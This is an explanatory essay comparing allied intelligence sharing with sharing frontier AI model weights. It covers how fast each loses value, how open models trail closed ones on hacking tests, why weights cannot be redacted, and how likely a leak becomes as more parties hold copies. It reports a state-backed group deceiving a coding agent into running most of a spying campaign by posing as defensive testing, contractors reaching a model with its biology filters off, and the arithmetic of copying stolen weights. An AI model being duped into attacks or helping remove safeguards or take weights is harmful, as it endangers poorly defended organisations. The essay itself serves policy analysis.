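# How Sharing Frontier AI Model Weights Differs from Sharing Intelligence

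## What is being compared when intelligence sharing is proposed as a model for AI?

The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of joint British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. Its founding document, the UKUSA Agreement, dates from 5 March 1946. Over the next ten years the two governments drafted appendices that also dealt with the other three countries, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US National Security Agency's page of declassified papers on the agreement. The partnership still centres on signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of foreign communications, although the five countries now share much else.

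Since 2023 some legislators and researchers have looked to this partnership as a precedent for sharing the most capable AI systems among allies. By 2026 the allies had a practical reason to care about access to these systems. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the United States lifted export controls on Fable and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, on 30 June, but that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

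Whether intelligence sharing fits as a precedent for AI depends on which kind of intelligence is compared with which way of sharing a model. Allies share several quite different things under the name "intelligence," and there are several ways to share a model.

### What the Five Eyes partners exchange

The most familiar item is the finished report, or intelligence product, such as a few pages on whether a government is about to test a missile. An analyst has weighed the evidence, and the reader gets the conclusion with little or no information about how it was obtained. In *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, a study based on more than 35 interviews, the security scholar Daniel Byman (2025) quotes a senior British official as saying that people in London and Washington who read signals reports seldom know which country produced them.

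Analysts produce the reports by interpreting raw intercepts, which are recorded calls and copied messages. The 1946 agreement already covered raw traffic as well as translations. A former official told Byman that raw material is valuable because it lets agencies check each other's work, which a finished report does not.

The partners also exchange methods and techniques, such as how to break a cipher or pick one useful signal out of thousands. The November 1945 draft agreement, released by the NSA, already provided for this. During the Cold War, the allied signals agencies also developed new technologies together, according to *The Case for Cooperation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Agencies guard their methods closely, since a leaked report can expose the sources and methods behind it. Byman found that officials worry more about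 sharing when the method is more sensitive.

The last category is equipment, which includes receivers, computers, terminals and secure networks. Byman lists technical supplies among what intelligence services in general give their partners. For the Five Eyes, he describes shared use more than gifts. The five countries jointly staff many important facilities, and Britain and Australia have special access to SIPRNet, an American network for classified material.

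A recipient may not pass intelligence on without the consent of the country that supplied it. The supplier also chooses what to release, and American officials mark a great deal of intelligence "NOFORN", meaning that no foreign national may see it. Even in the world's closest intelligence partnership, therefore, members share selectively rather than drawing at will from a common pool.

### Weights, answers and hosted access

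A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its core component is the model weights, a very long list of numbers set by training. When someone types a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and uses the result to predict the next fragment of text. It repeats this process for each fragment that follows. The software that carries out the multiplication is fairly short. The weights contain most of what the developer paid for in training, and anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run the model.

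The need for suitable hardware is a real restriction. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. For the model to answer at a useful speed, however, its weights have to be in the fast memory of the chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so it would take at least 13 of them just to hold a trillion weights. Serving a whole ministry or an army takes far more. A government that received a frontier model's weights but had no such chips could hardly use them.

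An ally could benefit from a model without receiving its weights. An official in Washington could put a question to the model and send the answer to Canberra. Or officials in Canberra could have hosted access, querying the model over a network while the weights stay on machines the owner controls. The owner can then record their queries, maintain safeguards (the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests) and cut the connection. The owner loses these controls if it transfers the weights, because the recipient runs its own copy on its own machines. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights), so the question of which allies may have a copy arises only for closed weights, which developers keep to themselves and those they choose.

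Set side by side, the two lists match up roughly as follows.

| What intelligence partners exchange | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Finished reports | A model's answers; written results of tests on a model |
| Raw intercepts | Training data; records of how people use a model |
| Methods and techniques | Training recipes, computer code, ways of testing for dangerous abilities |
| Equipment | Model weights and the chips to run them; hosted access, which is closer to a desk at a partner's facility |

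The comparison is easiest in the top row. Allies who send each other assessments of a foreign army could send each other assessments of an AI model in much the same way. Transferring weights belongs in the bottom row, where a precedent based on exchanging reports is much less useful.

### Proposals that invoke the Five Eyes

In November 2023, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Ro Khanna, who led a House Armed Services subcommittee, introduced *H. R. 6425 (Five Eyes countries AI initiative)* (2023) in the U.S. Congress, calling it the Five AIs Act. The announcement from Khanna's office, *Khanna, Gallagher Introduce Five AIs Act to Advance Development of AI* (2023), placed the initiative "within the Five Eyes framework". The bill met a warier reception in New Zealand, where RNZ's *Proposed 'Five AIs Act' may fire up military intelligence cold war* (2023) described a plan for the country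 to join in military AI to beat China.

A Senate version, the *Five AIs Act 2024*, came before the U.S. Congress the following May. It would have given the Secretary of Defense 90 days to set up a working group in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. The group's twelve tasks included comparing the AI systems that the five countries use in defence and intelligence, making those systems work together, testing them on combined data sets (including classified ones), writing a shared strategy for research and use, and advising members on export controls. The bill named the members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council as foreign partners. The inspector general of the American intelligence agencies and the corresponding offices abroad created this forum in 2017. Its members were an odd choice because they are oversight bodies that neither collect intelligence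 nor build models.

One clause of the bill directed the Secretary to seek to ensure that each country controlled, under its own export laws, any knowledge or technical data it produced in a joint project, and that no other member had jurisdiction over it. American export law tends to keep applying to American technical data abroad, so an ally that builds on such data may need Washington's permission to sell or pass on the result. The clause would have spared an Australian laboratory from needing that permission for its own work in a joint project. It protected each country's separate control and did not apply to models that private companies had trained outside the project. The bill did not require any country to share its model weights with another.

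Neither version became law. The House bill never got out of committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB6425* (2023), and AIP's *Five AIs Act* (2024) lists no action on the Senate version after its introduction. But much of the wording survived in the U.S. Congress's *Establishment of Department of Defense working group on multilateral artificial intelligence coordination*, enacted as section 1087 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Most of the section's seven tasks are close to tasks in the bill, and it has the same clause on technical data and the same closing date of 30 September 2028, which suggests that the drafters worked from the bill. They removed the Five Eyes, however. The group is for "allies and partners" whom the Secretary selects, the Director of National Intelligence has no part in it, and the definition of the uses it covers no longer includes intelligence.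 Legislators evidently thought that military cooperation on AI did not need to be built around the intelligence partnership.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, uses the precedent to support a much larger project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. One reason is the expected cost. He calculated that, if trends continued, the computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Another reason is that allies control things the project would need, such as the Dutch and Taiwanese parts of the chip supply chain. In return, the allies would gain access to advanced chips, which are needed as much for using a model on a large scale as for training it.

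Belfield's main analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid into an American-led project and received technology and aircraft according to their contributions. He brings up the Five Eyes when answering the objection that Washington might fear more participants would mean more spies. His example of such a spy is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive military intelligence with its NATO allies, and still more sensitive intelligence with the Five Eyes. He argues that those allies have satisfied Washington that they can keep secrets, and could do so again for AI under similarly strict rules.

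This is a fair answer to the charge that allies always leak, but it matters less to his plan than it first appears to, because he would also put the computing clusters inside the United States and have American security agencies guard them. Allies would pay, advise and receive some access, and the weights need never leave the country. He rates the project as less secure than a purely national one but more secure than a corporate one.

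The five governments' interior and security ministers have since taken up the subject together, at a meeting in Sydney in August 2026. Their communiqué, published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs as *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for closer government scrutiny. They did not mention weights, and they looked to companies for access.

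### The case for the comparison

The analogy works best for people and procedures. Whatever allies share, they need staff whom each government has vetted, channels that an adversary cannot easily read, and some confidence that the other side will keep its word. These take decades to build. The Five Eyes countries have them, but AI companies mostly lacked them when Belfield wrote. He cites a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from security level 1 to level 5. The top two levels protect against determined states. No company in 2024 met level 3, the standard for stopping criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. He expects that companies would need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top of the scale, along with background checks and windowless secure rooms that their engineers would hate.

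Byman describes how the five countries post liaison officers to one another, use common terms for classifying secrets and run joint communication channels. They have reportedly agreed not to spy on each other. Officers who have worked together for years know whom to call when formal channels stall. The partnership has demanded restraint from the beginning. Under the NSA's declassified regulations of 1946, the duty to protect communications intelligence never expired, and staff had to keep silent even about secrets that had already appeared in print. The partnership has also survived serious betrayals, from the Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five in Britain to Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Byman finds that cooperation has almost always resumed after leaks.

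Sharing AI would be lopsided, since the leading Western developers are American and allies have little to give in return. Critics of the analogy tend to overlook that intelligence sharing is lopsided too. Byman cites a 2017 report that the United States supplied 90 percent of the intelligence that Australia received through the Five Eyes. Australia contributes partly by covering its own region so that the Americans don't have to, which suggests that a partner can be worth having without contributing equally.

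The partnership still has problems. In the Second World War the British and Americans kept signals intelligence from much of Australia's cabinet because they thought security there was lax. Officials today complain that their computer systems often do not connect. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* adds that recent American conduct has upset allies' expectations of reciprocity. But these problems lie in the relationship itself, so they would hamper the sharing of both intelligence and models. An objection to the analogy has to rest on a difference between the two.

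Three differences between model weights and intelligence may matter most. First, weights keep working for as long as someone runs them, whereas a report on where a fleet was last week is soon useless. Second, governments own their intelligence, but companies own the leading models. Third, the Five Eyes partners built their arrangement against the Soviet Union, and it is unclear whether they fear any one thing about AI in the same way. They did jointly warn in June 2026 that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

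A difference between model weights and intelligence matters here if it changes whether allies can share a model at all, or how they would have to do it. Most differences do neither. For example, a report consists of sentences and a model consists of numbers, but this doesn't affect sharing. If durability makes one theft of weights far more damaging than one leaked report, that could change how allies share, since they might keep the weights on the owner's machines. If a government has no power to make a company part with its model, it may have nothing to share.

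## Do intelligence reports go out of date faster than model weights?

Most intelligence reports that allies exchange go out of date faster than a model does. But intelligence agencies also hold secrets that stay valuable for decades, while a model can lose its lead over rivals within months.

### Why some intelligence expires and some lasts

A report on a ship's position or a planned attack soon loses most of its value, because the ship moves on and the attack is either launched or called off. *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023), the British Ministry of Defence's manual on intelligence, includes this in its definition of current intelligence, which it describes as reflecting "a moment in time" and as "perishable". How quickly it goes out of date depends on who needs it. According to an undated American military briefing, *Commander's Intelligence Requirements*, day-old information may be good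 enough for a commander responsible for a whole theatre of war, while information that is 15 minutes old may be too old for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers.

The British manual also has a category called basic intelligence, which goes out of date more slowly. It covers matters such as an army's organisation and equipment or a country's infrastructure. Planners use it as reference material, and much of it stays accurate for years. Staff still have to update it continuously, and the manual treats all intelligence as subject to expiry.

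That rule applies more to reports than to the means of obtaining them. When codebreakers break a cipher, each message they read may be worthless by the evening, but they can keep reading new ones until the other side changes the cipher. A well-placed agent can also stay valuable after individual reports go out of date. Byman notes that access can take years to build, so agencies in a crisis often have to draw on partners who already have it. The agent's identity must also stay secret long after the last report stops being useful, because exposure could still get the agent killed.

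American declassification rules reflect this difference. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, automatically declassified most historically valuable records after 25 years. Agencies could hold back some records for longer, including those that would reveal a human source or weaken American codes and codebreaking. Beyond 50 years, only the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction could routinely stay secret. Weapon designs can stay secret because someone could still build the weapon, and in this respect they are closer to model weights than any report is.

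Raw intercepts can even gain value with age. During the Second World War, the US Army collected thousands of enciphered Soviet cables that nobody could read. American codebreakers worked on them from 1943 to 1980, with British help, in what became the Venona project. They succeeded partly because the Soviet side had mistakenly issued some pages of its single-use keys twice. In 1949, cables from five years earlier led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy in Belfield's example. Soviet agents had told Moscow about the project by then, but Moscow could not take back the messages the Americans already had.

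A broken cipher is more fragile than such an archive, since it is useful only while the other side doesn't know about the break. The same is true of an agent. According to *JDP 2-00*, once an opponent discovers a source, the information may stop, the opponent may use the source to pass on false information, or the source may be physically harmed.

### A model's lead and its abilities

Model weights don't wear out, so a computer that runs them in 2036 will produce the same range of answers as one that runs them today. A model's knowledge does age, because its training data stops at a certain date and the user has to supply documents for anything later. Its skill at translating, programming or finding flaws in software depends much less on how recent that data is.

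The world around the model changes, however, and this reduces both the model's lead and the absolute danger of its abilities, but at different rates. Its lead over what others can use shrinks whenever a rival improves. But a model that can break into a certain kind of computer network will still be able to do so after ten better models have come out. That ability becomes less dangerous only as the owners of such networks improve their defences.

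Suppose a model finds a flaw in a web browser. The flaw is very useful to an attacker until the browser's maker issues a fix and users install it, so the discovery goes out of date much as an intelligence report does. But the attacker can then use the model to search the new version for flaws, or use the old flaw against people who have not updated. Defenders are safe from the model only if they fix flaws at least as fast as it finds them.

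Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, suggest in *Sovereign by necessity?* that frontier models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also see some reason for optimism, because the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. An organisation with sound basic security can thus make an older model much less dangerous to itself. It cannot do the same for its suppliers, or for a hospital that runs unsupported equipment, so the danger from a given model fades much faster in some places than in others.

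The danger can also grow for a while without any change to the weights. People find better ways to instruct a model and better tools to connect it to, and the computing needed to run it becomes cheaper.

### An illustrative half-life

A simple formula makes the difference in speed easier to see. Suppose that the value of something halves at regular intervals:

V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

If an intelligence report has a half-life of one day, meaning that it loses half its remaining value each day, then after a week it keeps 1/128 of its original value, or less than 1 percent. If a model's lead has a half-life of six months, it keeps about 97 percent of its value after a week. The lead takes 18 months to fall to 12.5 percent of its original value, while the report takes three days.

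Both half-lives and the smooth curve are assumptions. Some warnings are useful for an hour, while some basic intelligence is useful for ten years, and a warning tends to lose its value all at once when the attack begins. The model's half-life here applies only to its lead. A developer couldn't state a half-life in advance for the danger from the model's absolute abilities, because that half-life depends on what defenders do, and h is infinite if they do nothing.

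Measurements of the lead can replace the guess of six months. Several groups track how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This gap is a useful measure because once an open model reaches a given level, any government or criminal group with enough computers can have one that capable, whatever the owner of the original closed model decides.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

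Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of AI progress. The strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model had not become any worse. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it falls. Raschka found that several earlier flagship models had been roughly two to six months behind at launch. He also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

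Other general measurements give similar results. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found that the lag has averaged four months since January. Their research group, Epoch AI, had found a lag of three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

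In hacking, open models trail by somewhat more. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill. The seven-month estimate comes from long simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. In one of these attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, for an estimated $46 per run compared with $85, so those who catch up later may also pay less.

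Later results suggest that this gap has not closed. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill, though they warned that some scores were based on only a few tests. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap had "broadly held" by December. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months later.

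The formula gives the following results with half-lives in the range of these lags.

| Half-life of the lead | Left after a week | Left after 6 months | Left after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95% | 25% | 2% |
| 4 months | 96% | 35% | 4% |
| 7 months | 98% | 55% | 17% |

These figures probably overstate how much value a lead keeps, because they treat the lag as a half-life. The lag is the time after which anyone can have roughly the ability that the leader had at the start. If a lead is valuable only while nobody else has the ability, its value drops to nothing after three to seven months, rather than to half. Some value may survive, since an open model that matches a closed one on average may still be weaker at particular tasks. On either reading, the lead loses at most about 5 percent of its value in a week, while the one-day report loses nearly all of its value.

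A lead over other closed models can disappear sooner. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten runs. About a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten. This did not make the ability available to everyone, because OpenAI can also choose its customers. But it gave allies a second possible supplier, in the same country as the first.

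### What the Kimi K3 test found

The average lag is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will become available to everyone. A July 2026 test by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much that timing can vary. The two bodies examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier at release.

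For their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Crashing the program is an early milestone, and the most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any commands on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any task, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

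The evaluators also ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The attack takes place on a simulated network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The results were closer on this test, but Kimi K3 was still well behind.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
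| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The closed models' lead lasted about three months, from April to July, if it is measured by when an open model first completed this attack at all. In July, closed models still led in completing the attack reliably and in taking full control through a flaw in V8, which no open model could yet do. A government deciding how long to restrict a model would need to know which of these abilities it was worried about.

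The test has limits that affect both sides of the comparison. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber rating rested on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had deliberately left a way through, and the models started with access to the network. UK AISI / CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when directed to.

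Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken Kimi K3, but anyone who downloaded the older model can still run it. A company with a network as weak as the simulated one is no safer from Kimi K3 today than it was in July, unless it has improved its defences.

AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders. Those who can use the best closed models may find and fix flaws in their own systems before open models with the same abilities become available. Early access to a model therefore loses value over time. If the lag is five months and an ally's cyber agency waits four months for access, it has one month left to prepare. The "timely access" that the five countries' ministers asked for in August has a deadline, much like a warning of an attack.

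### How far the contrast holds

Current intelligence goes out of date much faster than model weights. A report on a ship's position loses its value in hours or days, while a model keeps its lead for months and its abilities for as long as someone runs it. The difference is less clear for basic intelligence. A five-year-old survey of a harbour may still be useful to a navy, but a frontier model from 2021 has no lead left.

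The contrast doesn't hold for ciphers, agents and archives of intercepts, which can stay valuable for decades, far longer than any recent lead in AI. Codebreaking and intercepts are central to the Five Eyes' work, and the British-American security rules of 1946 already set no time limit on protecting communications intelligence. The partnership therefore has experience with secrets that matter for a long time.

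The objection is harder to answer when it is limited to what happens after an opponent discovers the secret. An opponent who learns that its cipher has been broken can change it, often quickly, which makes the break useless for new messages. If it learns instead that someone holds a model's weights, it cannot stop them working and can only strengthen its defences, which may mean repairs by thousands of separate organisations. An archive of intercepts also remains useful after discovery, as Venona did, but it contains only past messages, while a model can be used against targets that did not exist when it was trained. This matters most if weights leak, because a thief's copy works as well as the original.

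Whether a government benefits from waiting to share a model depends on its main concern. If it mainly wants to protect its lead, waiting six or seven months removes most of the reason to refuse. But by then the ally can probably download an open model that is about as good, so it gains little from the offer. The exception would be an ally that refuses to run Chinese models, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure in December. If the government is mainly afraid of misuse, waiting helps only as much as defences improve in the meantime.

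## What can a recipient do with weights that it cannot do with a report?

A recipient can copy a report as well as weights, so copying alone does not distinguish the two. Reports are much easier to copy. A spy can photograph ten pages with a phone, or read them and remember the main point, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights. According to RAND (2024), frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. An engineer could, however, memorise a model's architecture (the plan of its layers). A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of the techniques behind a model, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

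The more important difference is that a recipient with copied weights, and the chips to run them, has a working model rather than just the information in a report.

### One question or many

Suppose Canada receives an American assessment of a new Russian submarine. If Canadian officers then want to know about a different submarine, they have to ask for another report, and the United States can refuse. With a model's weights, the same officers could use the model to translate intercepted messages or look for flaws in their own navy's software without telling the United States. They could also use it in ways the United States would object to, such as looking for flaws in American networks.

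A recipient can use weights to help with questions that nobody had thought of when they were shared. Broken ciphers and archives of intercepts also allow this to some extent, but a break works on only one cipher and an archive covers only one set of messages. A frontier model is useful in many unrelated fields, so a government that shares one for translation also shares any ability it has in hacking or chemistry.

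A recipient of weights still needs reports. Weights contain no information about where a submarine is today, and even the most skilful model cannot work that out without fresh data. An ally that had to choose between American weights and American satellite pictures might well choose the pictures.

### Why an owner cannot redact a model

Before an agency shares a report, it can remove a source's name, make a location less precise or leave out a paragraph. The recipient still gets the useful part, and a leak exposes less. In the Second World War, British officials at first attributed decrypted German messages to an invented agent called Boniface.

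Owners have no reliable way to redact weights as they would a report. A model's skill at finding software flaws depends on weights throughout the model, many of which also matter for ordinary programming, so an engineer can't remove it by deleting one block of numbers before sending the file. The skills themselves also overlap, because a programmer has to recognise flaws before repairing them.

The owner can send a different model instead. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes Claude Gov, a group of models the company adapted for national security work. The most capable one was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the company's best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. An owner could likewise give allies an older model, or one trained without certain dangerous material. But it would still be sharing a whole model, and a weaker model is usually worse at the work the ally wanted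 it for.

Safeguards can't replace redaction either, because further training can weaken or reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately trained Claude Gov, which is for users with security clearances, to refuse fewer requests related to national security. Anyone with the weights, enough computing power and the necessary skill could make similar changes for other purposes. Some developers also run separate filters alongside the model, but a new holder doesn't have to install them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) therefore describes losing safeguards as much worse than losing expensive intellectual property.

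The freedom to adapt a model is also a large part of why a trusted ally would want the weights. Australia, for example, could train its copy on classified records that it would never send to an American company. But the owner can't limit this freedom to approved purposes.

### What the owner can see and stop

An owner that provides hosted access can usually see what people ask the model to do, which can shorten misuse even though it doesn't prevent it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group convinced the model it was doing defensive testing and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic could detect the campaign because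 the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run its own copy of the model, the company would have had no activity to examine.

A less serious incident in 2026 shows the same advantage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which they used outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks the key also worked for Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had not been enough, but it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the weights. If someone had, they could have kept using their copy after Anthropic closed the route.

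Allies worry about this same power to cut off access. When the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it disabled the models for everyone, and users in allied governments lost access without warning. A government with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the models.

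A country can't take back a report or model weights once an ally has them, but it can stop sending new ones. Most reports soon go out of date, so an ally takes the threat of a cutoff seriously, which gives the supplier some influence over how the ally behaves. The threat is weaker with weights because the ally keeps a working model, but it still matters because that model falls behind newer ones within months and the ally will want the next version.

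An owner that provides hosted access keeps the weights and can withdraw the service, but it may be unable to see what the model is doing in the most sensitive work. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work, and Anthropic acknowledged in its February report that it was not monitoring how people used the model. Allied governments would probably insist on similar privacy for their own classified questions.

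A developer can also gain some of a better model's capability by training its own model on the better model's answers, a process called distillation. In September 2026, American security agencies warned that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. Distillation takes many queries, which gives the owner a chance to notice and block them, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets the original model all at once.

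### What each kind of leak costs

Suppose a newspaper prints a secret allied report that a foreign general has ordered troops to a border. The general's government learns that others know its plan and may work out how they found out. If it then changes its codes or arrests an agent, the allies lose all later reports from that source. This loss can matter far more than the leaked fact, which would have become public anyway when the troops arrived.

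When someone steals weights, the owner's copy keeps working as before, so the owner may not notice for a long time. An adversary gains a capability that only the owner had. The theft can also make the owner's copy less safe to rely on, since the adversary can use its own copy to search privately for inputs that trick the model and then try them on the owner's service.

The thief also avoids most of the expense of developing the model. RAND argues that someone with stolen weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or less than $7 for a million words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

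RAND notes that by 2024, one leading model and possibly a second had leaked and could not be recovered. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online while Meta was offering it only to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks came after the developer had begun sharing the model with selected outsiders, as a government sharing weights with allies would. Neither leak caused a known disaster, probably because models at the time had few very dangerous capabilities.

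A leaked report can do more harm than leaked weights. A report that exposes an agent can get the agent killed within days, while the leak of a weak model may cost its owner only money. A leaked report mostly harms the supplier and its sources, whereas a stolen model that can break into computer networks endangers anyone with poor defences, including people in countries that had no part in the decision to share it.

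### Copying a model and running it

Kimi K3 gives a realistic idea of the quantities involved. Its weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them, but the leading American companies don't publish the size of their models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. Developers can often store each one in as few as 4 bits with little loss of quality. The arithmetic is then as follows:

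- File size: 2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes.
- Copying time at 10 gigabits per second: 11.2 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.
- Accelerators (chips for AI calculations) with 192 gigabytes of memory each: 1,400 ÷ 192 = 7.3, so at least eight.

Storing the weights more precisely takes more of everything.

| Bits per weight | File size | Copying time | Accelerators needed to hold it |
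|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 19 minutes | 8 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 37 minutes | 15 |
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 75 minutes | 30 |

The copying times assume that the thief can use the whole connection, which owners can prevent. Anthropic's report lists limits on how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that removing a model of several terabytes takes longer and is easier to detect. If a limit held a thief to 1 megabit per second, the smallest version in the table would take about 130 days to copy. By then an open-weight model might be about as good, so a limit can be useful even if it only delays the theft. But it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and it doesn't protect a copy that the owner has already delivered to an ally.

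Running the model is harder than copying it. In the 4-bit version, the weights fill 1,400 of the 1,536 gigabytes of memory on eight accelerators. The remaining 136 gigabytes must hold the temporary data for each conversation. That might be enough for a small team, but not for a whole civil service.

Eight accelerators fit in a single server, though, and a hostile group doesn't need to serve a whole country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public models of early 2026 could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per attempt. One server could support many such attempts. The chip shortage therefore restricts an ally that wants to use a model throughout its government more than it restricts a thief with a few targets.

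### More holders, more chances of a leak

Each organisation that stores a copy gives thieves another place to look. If each of n holders has the same probability p of a leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent of one another, the probability of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one holder avoids a leak, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n holders do. If p is 3 percent a year, five holders have about a 14 percent chance of at least one leak in a year and a 37 percent chance over three years. The 3 percent is only an illustration, because frontier developers have suffered too few known thefts for anyone to estimate the real figure.

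The assumption of independence is doubtful because allies buy similar equipment and software, so a single unknown flaw could expose all five at once. Such shared flaws would make the formula overstate the risk of at least one leak. That risk would range from 3 percent, the same as for a single holder, if the holders always leaked together or not at all, to 15 percent if no two ever leaked in the same year. The independent case is close to that upper limit. Five simultaneous leaks would also do little more harm than one, since an adversary needs only one good copy.

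A bigger problem is that p is unlikely to stay fixed, because attackers look for the weakest holder. Suppose that four allies have a 1 percent risk each and the fifth has 11 percent. The average is still 3 percent, and the formula gives a combined risk of 14.5 percent, almost the same as before. But if attackers find the weakest ally and put all their effort there, its risk might rise to 25 percent, and the combined risk can't be lower than that. The owner then learns very little from the average level of security. A sensible owner would inspect the weakest member before admitting it and refuse a copy to any member that failed.

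Allies would also not be the first outside holders of the weights. Anthropic's February report lists its main commercial models as available directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights already run in other companies' data centres. If each holder carried a 3 percent risk, going from four holders to eight would raise the combined risk from 11.5 percent to 21.6 percent.

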